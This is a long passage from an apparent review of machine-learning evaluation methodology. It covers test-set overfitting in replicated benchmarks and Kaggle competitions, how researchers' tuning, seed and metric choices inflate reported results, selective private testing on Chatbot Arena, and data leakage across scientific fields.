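The CIFAR-10 models all lost about the same amount of accuracy on the probit scale, so there is still no sign that the later ones had overfitted more. These figures are rough because the new CIFAR-10 test set has only 2,000 images. On ImageNet, the better models lost slightly more, which could mean a little overfitting or a wider range of difficulty among the new images.

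Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design would miss overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every compared model on the test set.

### A bias in how the images were chosen

Small changes in the choice of images had a large effect on the scores. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures as their main one, and all three had correct labels. On the main set, which used matched selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points below that on the old test set. It was 3.2 points below when they took only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above when they took the most frequently selected pictures in each class.

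*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching had made the main test set harder. With around ten workers per picture, a selection frequency is only an estimate. Suppose 90% of all workers would select a clear picture and 60% an ambiguous one, and that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear but only 20% of those in the Flickr pool. If eight out of ten workers select a picture from ImageNet, it has an 86% chance of being clear. If eight out of ten select a picture from Flickr, the chance is only 29%, because the pool contains so many ambiguous pictures that some get a high score by luck. Matching on observed frequency therefore replaces a picture that is probably clear with one that is probably ambiguous.

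Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new workers needed a good record on earlier tasks, which may explain why both figures rose. The bias also appeared in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' answers per picture instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

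They then reweighted the new images to match the old ones' selection frequencies. Using the new workers' answers directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 answers leave some noise, and a statistical model that allowed for it reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it was no longer clearly above one. This removes one argument against adaptive overfitting but doesn't provide evidence for it, because equally difficult images would produce a slope of one if later models had not overfitted more than earlier ones.

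Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting and how much from differences in the pictures. Some of it may come from further selection bias. Two groups of workers had approved the old pictures, one when ImageNet was built and the other when the task was repeated years later, but only the second group had approved the new ones. Some labels are also ambiguous, which a single accuracy figure does not show. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, three trained people relabelled 40,000 pictures from the old and new test sets, and about 20% had more than one valid label.

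### 120 Kaggle competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of recreating an old distribution by using Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually shuffles a competition's test examples and splits them into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which are in which part. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. If the split is random, the two parts come from the same distribution, and the difference between a submission's public and private scores estimates the adaptivity gap.

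The study covered 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 used accuracy as the metric, the largest with more than 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues examined these 34 in three increasingly strict ways. They first plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In all but one of the 34 competitions, the fitted line stayed close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

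They next looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, which had the most opportunity to overfit. Of the four competitions with the most submissions, two showed no noticeable gap between public and private scores. In a contest to predict which car insurance customers would buy, the public scores of the top submissions were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher than the public ones. In the other competitions too, any overfitting among the top submissions typically raised public scores by less than one point.

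Finally, they calculated the probability that a random split, with each submission's total number of mistakes held fixed, would put its public and private scores at least as far apart as they were. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the four competitions, especially among the top submissions. However, the test is very sensitive. The insurance contest had nearly 200,000 test examples and accuracies around 55%, so a gap of one percentage point is about four standard deviations. The test also treats submissions as independent, but many competitors use the same software, so a chance gap in one model reappears in many others.

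Five of the 34 competitions had much larger average gaps than the rest:

- A contest to identify floor surfaces from a robot's sensors had the largest gap, and its organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. *Surface Type Classification for Autonomous Robot Indoor Navigation* (2019), which probably describes the same contest, says the organisers tried 1,000 random splits and kept the one whose two parts were most alike.
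- One contest used about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would.
- One had a public test set of 90 examples. At 80% accuracy, chance alone gives a score on 90 examples a standard deviation of 4.2 points.
- Two had private test sets of 100 and 209 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable for the contest with the faulty split, but more debatable for the one with the small public test set, because theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, and 90 examples are too few to distinguish overfitting from bad luck. The results support the narrower conclusion that competitors rarely overfit large, randomly split test sets by much. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable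 minimum.

They found a similar pattern in the 86 competitions with other metrics, but couldn't calculate margins of error because they had no individual predictions. They also left out contests to predict quantities. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) partly fills that gap with six contests on predicting future values. It found no substantial overfitting to the data that competitors used to choose models, possibly because they could see their scores drop on the public leaderboard in time to respond.

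Individual competitors can still hurt their own results by tuning to the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reviews a competition entry whose public score depended on 103 images. Design decisions that had changed the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private data as well, but those with smaller effects did not. The leaderboard showed scores to five decimal places, but their standard error was probably between 0.005 and 0.008, so an improvement of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being real.

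An evaluation set of ten thousand examples may be too small when software searches for improvements. Sun and colleagues tested existing methods on self-modifying AI systems, and with a set of that size, one method still accepted 71 changes that were not real improvements.

The Kaggle comparison also can't reveal shortcuts or leaks, however many examples it uses, because the public and private parts come from the same shuffled pool and contain the same ones. The fake-news classifiers that recognised a publisher's style would have scored about 99% on both parts. A small gap between the two scores rules out adaptive overfitting, but the model may still fail on data from other sources.

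### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship between accuracy on the original and rebuilt test sets turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and shifted data. They put the accuracies on the probit scale and measured how well a line fitted them by R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains. R² was 0.995 for CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

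The lines ran below the diagonal, so accuracy on new data was lower but predictable. To find out why, Miller and colleagues took models trained only on ImageNet, which had not specialised in the original CIFAR-10 data, and had them classify CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracy still fell on the rebuilt test set, but by less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the ordinary drop comes partly from specialising in the original data and partly from harder images.

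The pattern does not hold in some important cases. In a benchmark for finding tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored between 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and 95% on those from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, so random seeds were not the only cause. For wildlife camera photographs, the R² between scores at familiar and new locations was 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different linear trend.

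Miller and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which a line appears. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d-dimensional space, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A linear classifier is sensitive to one direction, and when d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to it. The random part of the shift therefore affects all such classifiers about equally, and deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The argument fails if the shift is related to what particular models have learned, or if the noise in the new data has a different structure from the variation in the old. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, but noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93.

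Reversing a shortcut breaks the linear relationship between models' accuracy on old and new test sets, because it most hurts the models that rely on the cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation on a text classification task with a misleading cue. Ordinary training scored 87.0% and invariant risk minimisation 72.6% when the cue agreed with the right answer. The ranking reversed when the cue contradicted the answer, with ordinary training at 57.4% and invariant risk minimisation at 67.1%.

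It is also hard to tell in advance where this will happen. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. The algorithms failed on datasets whose groups combined a category with a strongly correlated cue, but did not fail this way when the groups had no such cue.

### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, whose group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studies benchmarks, argues that benchmarks produce dependable rankings but not dependable scores. He thinks this explains how ImageNet could guide nearly a decade of progress even though researchers ignored the textbook rule about locking test sets away.

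*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tests this idea with a dataset meant to resemble ImageNet only in size. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 unrelated classes that do not occur in ImageNet and collected 1,000 web images for each by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, without checking the labels. They trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the oldest on both datasets.

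The researchers retrained every network on the new data, so this experiment compares designs. It does not show that a network already trained on ImageNet would keep its rank on other data. The nine designs also span about a decade, and large differences between designs are the easiest to reproduce.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found a much weaker link between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other datasets when they tested stronger models on practical tasks. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes, such as detecting eye disease or identifying crop damage. Models with better ImageNet accuracy generally did better, but above 70% on ImageNet, each further point added at most about 0.05 points on four of the six datasets. Accuracy on the satellite dataset was already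 about 99%, which left little room for improvement. There was still room on the eye disease dataset, where more varied training images improved the results but newer model designs did not. Fang and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers trained 500 networks from scratch and found that their ImageNet accuracy correlated poorly with their accuracy on other datasets.

Most of this evidence comes from image classification, where test sets are large. Datasets for recognizing human activities from wearable sensors are small and differ in their sensors and sampling rates. *HARENA* (2026) warns that a ranking may not carry over from one type of sensor to another. Researchers in that field often decide which parts of a model to keep based on the same average score they later report, and *HARENA* reports no known study that has measured the resulting overfitting.

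A dependable ranking of models is not enough for some purposes. A hospital can use the ranking to choose between two tumour detectors, but to decide whether to use a detector at all, it needs to know how many tumours the detector will miss.

Hardt does not expect the stability of the ImageNet years to continue for language models, and gives two reasons. The first is that benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can change the order of the top ones. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models are added, which take the last two places on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

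The other reason is that training on large crawls of the internet prepares some models better than others. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. The resulting ranking shows which model does best after equal preparation. Someone who plans to use a model as released may need a different ranking.

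## How researchers' choices change the reported result

Hardt's proposal would give every model the same preparation before a comparison. Researchers who introduce a new method usually run the comparison themselves. They choose the data, the metric and the rival methods, decide how long to tune each one, and pick which runs to publish. They may be able to defend each decision and still publish a misleading result.

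### How a score can rise without anyone breaking a rule

Suppose a team compares its new classifier with an older one. It is usually free to choose:

- The datasets and how to split them. If the new method wins on six datasets out of ten, a paper about those six reports a win on every dataset.
- The metric. If 62.5% of the test patients are ill, a model that calls everybody ill has an accuracy of 62.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on ill patients and on healthy ones, is 50%.
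- The tuning budget. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the scores of both vary between settings with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 100 settings for the new method then beats the best of ten for the old one by an average of 1.9 points.
- The random seeds. Ten runs of one method give ten scores, and the team can publish the highest.
- The prompt and the number of attempts, if the model is a language model. A majority vote over many answers usually scores higher than a single answer.
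- The stopping point. Scores go up and down during training, so a team that saves 20 versions of a model has 20 chances of a lucky one.
- The runs to report. A team that gets a bad result looks for a fault in the run and may find a reason to discard it. It is less likely to look for faults in a good one.

Some of these choices, such as picking the luckiest seed, inflate the score, as does reporting the best of many models on a reused test set. Unequal tuning instead leads a team to credit its method for an improvement that came from tuning. The well-tuned model is still better than the badly tuned one and will probably stay better on new data, so a rebuilt test set would not reveal the mistake.

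In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) catalogue 44 practices that can make a result look better than it is or prevent others from checking it. They judge that 26 could plausibly happen by accident. Most involve contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting. Under cherry-picking, they distinguish "nerfing", or weakening a baseline, for example by tuning it less, from "hacking", or choosing shared settings after seeing the results. When Google launched Gemini, it scored the model on school maths problems by majority vote over 32 answers, and compared that score with one for a version of GPT-4 that did not use voting. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. Llama-65B, an early model from Meta, scored much lower on a multiple-choice benchmark with one evaluation program than with two others,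 because of tiny differences in how the programs laid out the prompt.

Leech and colleagues say that their catalogue does not measure how common these practices are or how much they inflate scores on average. They give two reasons to expect the practices. First, inventors have to certify their own methods as the best available, and journals and conferences seldom accept negative results. Second, companies use benchmark scores to sell products and may not mind if a high score is due to test questions in the training data.

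### The comparison with psychology

Psychologists faced this problem earlier, when other teams repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare that replication crisis with the errors researchers have found in machine learning in *The worst of both worlds*.

A typical psychology paper claims a statistically significant difference between two groups of people, which the analyst may have reached through choices like those Simmons and colleagues simulated. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. Machine-learning researchers have similar freedom when they try to show that a new method beats the best earlier one on a benchmark, as they typically do. For instance, they can filter a translation dataset in ways that happen to make the task easier.

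Noise comes from different sources in psychology and machine learning. Many psychology experiments use few participants and imprecise measurements, so a statistically significant result is likely to exaggerate the real effect. Machine-learning researchers often have large test sets, and Hullman and colleagues think this has encouraged them to believe that high accuracy on huge datasets excuses them from stating how uncertain their claims are. A large test set does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the random seed, the tuning or the choice of dataset, and when a paper does not disclose these, its claims are hard to refute. Hullman and colleagues are more hopeful about machine learning than about social psychology, because machine-learning researchers already treat a failure to learn as a technical problem to solve.

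### One set of results and 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how far such choices can move a ranking. They took the results of a published study that compared 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, using 18 datasets. They then varied four decisions:

- which datasets to count, with nine options: all 18, or roughly half of them, such as those with more patients or those with fewer
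- which of two metrics to use
- how to fill in a missing result when a method failed to run, with four options
- how to combine the results across datasets, with four options, such as the average score or the number of wins

These make 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations, each with its own ranking. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second in at least one. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, ignores all differences between patients, yet it came third in some rankings. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

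No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who makes the four decisions one at a time, each time keeping the option that most favours a chosen method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. For 11 of the 13, at most two of the decisions made any difference.

The rankings still showed some consistency. Three methods never came last, and a model that used only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations. The choice of metric and datasets affected the rankings most. One metric measures only whether a model puts patients in the right order of risk, while the other also measures whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. The rankings therefore differed partly because the metrics reflect different views of what a good method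 should do, and a paper that reports both lets readers decide which matters more.

### Choices in a pneumonia benchmark

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) examines choices about how to train and score models. The researchers used a popular collection of children's chest X-rays, where the task is to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs. They trained eight pretrained networks, and one small network from scratch.

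Researchers have to decide how high a network's output probability must be to count as pneumonia. Changing this threshold from the default of 0.5 to one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by an average of 0.090. That is larger than the 0.060 gap between the best and worst of the eight pretrained networks when thresholds were chosen on validation data.

Whether the researchers retrained a whole network or only its last layer also changed how the eight networks ranked. DenseNet-121 had the highest balanced accuracy when they retrained only the last layer, but came seventh when they retrained the whole network. ResNet-50 rose from fifth to first. With 618 test images, some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. Vangala and colleagues also claim that the training method mattered more than the choice of network. They report that it changed AUC by 0.044 on average,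 and put the spread between networks at 0.026. They have less support for this claim than for their findings about the threshold, because their own table of results contradicts it. The AUCs in that table range from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081.

The choice of split had an even larger effect. Vangala and colleagues gave a simple model only the properties of each image file, such as its size and compression settings, and not the picture itself. In cross-validation within the training images, where the model repeatedly trains on four fifths of them and predicts the rest, its balanced accuracy was 0.992. On the official test set it was 0.496, no better than guessing. The two classes of training images had evidently been stored or processed differently.

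Some published studies merged the official training and test images and split them again at random. This spreads any traces of file processing over both sets, which makes the test easier. Two of these studies report accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988, whereas one of the best networks in the new study reached 0.858 on the official test set. The studies differ in other ways too, and nobody has shown that the networks in those two studies used such traces.

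### Old methods with equal tuning

If new methods owe their lead to better tuning, the lead should shrink when researchers tune the old methods equally well. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested this on models that predict the next word of a text. They compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. They gave all three the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same software to search for good settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one typical model.

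The table gives the results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

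In the published figures, the highway network was 3.6 points better than the LSTM and NAS was 5.0 points better. After equal tuning, they were worse than the LSTM by 3.9 and 1.4 points. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds and concluded that a difference of 1.0 points was reliable. The LSTM also did best on a second dataset. On a third, where models predict single characters, the LSTM and the highway network performed about equally, but neither matched the best published highway network, which had trained for about ten times as long.

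On the study's second dataset, tuning alone changed a small LSTM's perplexity from 83.2, with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank, to 69.1, with settings chosen for the dataset itself. That 14-point difference is larger than the gap of about ten points between the best and worst designs of the same size.

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, leaving less to gain from further tuning. Another team working at the same time reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank with an LSTM of the same size, so the LSTM's good result did not depend on one laboratory's software.

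Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a similar comparison of image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. They tested seven variants with nearly the same architecture on four datasets. For each variant on each dataset, they tried 100 random settings, then retrained with the best setting using 50 seeds. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of the generated and real images and is lower for better images.

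Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats a version from the original GAN paper. A weaker variant with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Their results were less uniform than this conclusion suggests. On photographs of faces, the original version scored 55.0 and the best newer variant 30.0, where lower is better. On handwritten digits, that same variant did much worse than the original, scoring 20.3 against 6.8. Another variant, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score than the original on all four datasets, but its lead on the digits was only 0.1, well within the variation between seeds. Some of the claimed progress was therefore real, but readers could not have told how much from papers that reported only their best scores.

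Less of the reported progress held up in recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They reproduced 12 and compared them with a consistent set of older baselines. Conceptually simple methods, such as linear models or finding the most similar users or items, could outperform 11 of the 12. No complex neural method was consistently better than existing learning-based methods.

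Sceptics can also make choices that favour their conclusion. A team that sets out to show that an old method is as good as a new one may tune the old one more thoroughly. Leech and colleagues mention papers in which researchers debunked language models but had quietly tested GPT-3.5 instead of the stronger GPT-4.

### Seeds and software in reinforcement learning

The choice of runs matters most when results vary widely from run to run. In reinforcement learning, small early differences between runs can grow during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm, TRPO, to train a simulated two-legged robot to run. They repeated the training ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves. The difference was statistically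 significant (p = 0.0016).

Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in about six of these the two groups should differ at the 5% level by chance. The experiment therefore shows what can happen but does not estimate how often it does. It is still worrying, because Henderson and colleagues cite papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

The software made an even larger difference. With the same network layout, three public implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A researcher could use any of the three as a baseline and accurately call it TRPO. Another algorithm, PPO, scored 2,790 on a hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one that other papers had used.

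The choice of task can also change which algorithm scores best. Of four algorithms, DDPG had the highest average on the running task and the lowest on the other three tasks, so researchers who tested only running would have recommended it.

### Testing each method on its rival's benchmark

If researchers choose tests that suit their own methods, those methods should do worse on tests designed by others. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, checked this with "cross-design validation". For each of two biology tasks, they took two papers that had introduced methods for the task, reproduced both sets of results, and then evaluated each method with the other paper's data, rival methods and metrics.

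The first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. Both papers took their data from the same public archive, but one used 34 datasets and three competing methods, while the other used ten datasets and nine competing methods. Both compared their new method with SNF but ran SNF with different settings. For example, one paper allowed at most five clusters and the other allowed 15. When each new method was run on the other paper's tests, one did worse than in its own paper, while the other, NEMO, still did well.

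The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between groups of samples, using simulated data. A method called SFMEB ranked first in 13 of 15 settings on its inventors' test but last in 17 of 24 on the other paper's test. The other paper's method, MBCdeg, ranked last in 10 of 15 settings on SFMEB's test. Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the competing methods.

Three of the four methods therefore did worse outside their original evaluations. Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that four methods are too few to generalise from. The four may also not be typical, because most of the papers the team considered did not come with working code for their results. The team also found an error in the code for SFMEB's evaluation that had made some rival methods look better than they were, so SFMEB's inventors had understated its lead.

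Christina Sauer, who published this experiment and the one with 288 rankings under the name Nießl, discusses both in a doctoral thesis, *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (2025). Sauer cites another study in which most new methods did worse in later papers by other researchers than in the papers that introduced them. Selective choices could explain the drop, but the inventors may also know how to use their method better than later researchers do, or later researchers may have tested it on data for which nobody had recommended it. The drop alone therefore does not show that the original papers were biased.

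### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the first should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests. The researchers came from Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and from several universities and institutes. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and published a rating for only one. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They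 found none from academic laboratories.

Publishing only the best variant biases the rating upward because a measured rating is a model's true rating plus some luck in the votes. The variant with the highest measured rating probably has a high true rating, but it has probably also been lucky. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the luck has a standard deviation of about six points. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had each received that many votes, the best rating would have been about 13 points too high on average.

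Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise.

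LMArena had a stronger objection to the size of the claimed effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants, and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures depend on how much they assumed the variants differ. If variants do differ that much, most of the gain comes from finding a model that voters prefer, which LMArena regards as a purpose of the site. LMArena estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This estimate is plausible, since the calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants. LMArena added that the bias fades as new votes arrive after release.

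The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena replied that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, that large laboratories submit more because they build more models, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had learned that companies were testing multiple variants only from conversations with the organisers. LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future version of its policy that every company may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version had not made this clear.

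Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on the site, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, companies with more data can raise their models' ratings without improving them much on other tasks.

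### What the remedies achieve

Equal tuning has had the largest measured effect. It reversed the order of the language models and, in DomainBed, removed most of the reported gains of methods meant to avoid shortcuts. But equal tuning is hard to define. Giving every method the same number of trials favours those with few settings to tune, which Lucic and colleagues accept as fair because users face the same difficulty. Giving every language model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may not suit another, but letting the prompts differ gives researchers another choice to exploit. Equal tuning also takes a lot of computation. The comparison of GANs would have taken a single graphics processor almost seven years, and the computation required grows with the size of the models and datasets.

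Running several seeds shows whether a difference between methods exceeds the noise, but it does not correct for a badly tuned baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need about four runs of each method if the difference is two standard deviations between runs, 16 if it is one, and 63 if it is half of one. Reinforcement learning studies often use five runs, which can reliably detect only large differences.

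Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing its results. Leech and colleagues recommend it for evaluations, which are easier to plan than the design of a model, but they give no evidence of how much it would reduce inflated results. Nießl and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they exchanged the two papers' tests and fixed each method's settings before seeing how it performed. Such a plan would stop researchers from switching metrics or dropping datasets afterwards, but they could still plan a comparison that favours their method.

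Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena planned a milder change. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark the published rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. If the rating combines old and new votes, a model with 3,000 votes from before its release would still have 60% of the original bias when the site removes the label.

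## Reviews of published studies across scientific fields

Scientists now use machine learning to predict court rulings, diagnoses and civil wars, and they cite a model's accuracy as evidence for their claims. Unlike Kaggle competitors, they usually have the whole dataset from the start, so information from the test data can leak into the model at many points. A company can discover such a leak by trying out its model on a small scale, but scientists whose work ends with a test score do not have this check.

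### How many papers contain leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Their 2023 article covers 22 reviews from 17 fields, which found leakage in 294 papers. They also keep a running list on a website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024, it had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews, as these examples show:

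| Field | Year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology | 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Computer security | 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Clinical epidemiology | 2019 | 71 | 48 | 68% |
| Genomics | 2022 | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology | 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Software engineering | 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% |
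| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Kapoor and Narayanan's list gives the number of papers reviewed for 20 of its 41 reviews. Together these 20 reviews covered 1,014 papers and found leakage in 560 of them, or 55%. Without the review of legal studies, the share is 48%. Neither figure is an estimate of how common leakage is in science, because the list includes only reviews that had found errors, and researchers are more likely to review a field's methods if they already suspect a problem. Seven of the 21 reviews without a paper count each criticise a single paper. The list is still good evidence that leakage occurs in many fields.

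The count of affected papers is probably too low, because most reviewers read only the articles, not the code, and missed any error not evident in the text. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their total a lower bound.

The count also depends on what reviewers treat as an error. An early draft by Kapoor and Narayanan, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), included pitfalls of any kind and listed 62 of 62 papers in a radiology review and 30 of 30 in a computer security review. The later list, which focuses on leakage, has 16 and 22 papers from the same two reviews. A preprint of the journal article, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed 329 papers from 20 reviews. That total fell by 35 before publication, even though the number of reviews rose.

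An affected paper's conclusion may still be correct. According to the Princeton University website, the evidence in such a paper falls short of the accepted standard, or its claim holds in fewer circumstances than stated. Finding out which claims still hold requires correcting the error and rerunning the analysis, which few of the reviewers did.

### Three families of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, which they group into three families.

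One family of errors consists of failures to keep the training and test data apart. The most basic is having no test set at all, as in all 15 papers in a review of research on family relations. Other cases are harder to notice. When an illness is rare, researchers often copy the records of ill patients so that the model trains on more of them, which is called oversampling. If they make ten copies of each record and then put a random fifth of the data in the test set, almost every ill patient in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set. The chance that all nine other copies are also in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Vandewiele and colleagues, who studied the effects of oversampling, found leakage in 21 of 24 medical papers. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, cite work showing that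 malware researchers leaked test data for three decades through a subtle mistake in how they adjusted for a target rate of false alarms.

Another family of problems involves inputs that the model should not have. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The networks learned to look for the drain, but patients who already have one don't need the diagnosis. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on the groups of patients that mattered clinically. No general test can determine whether an input is legitimate, because that depends on how the data were produced and what the model is for.

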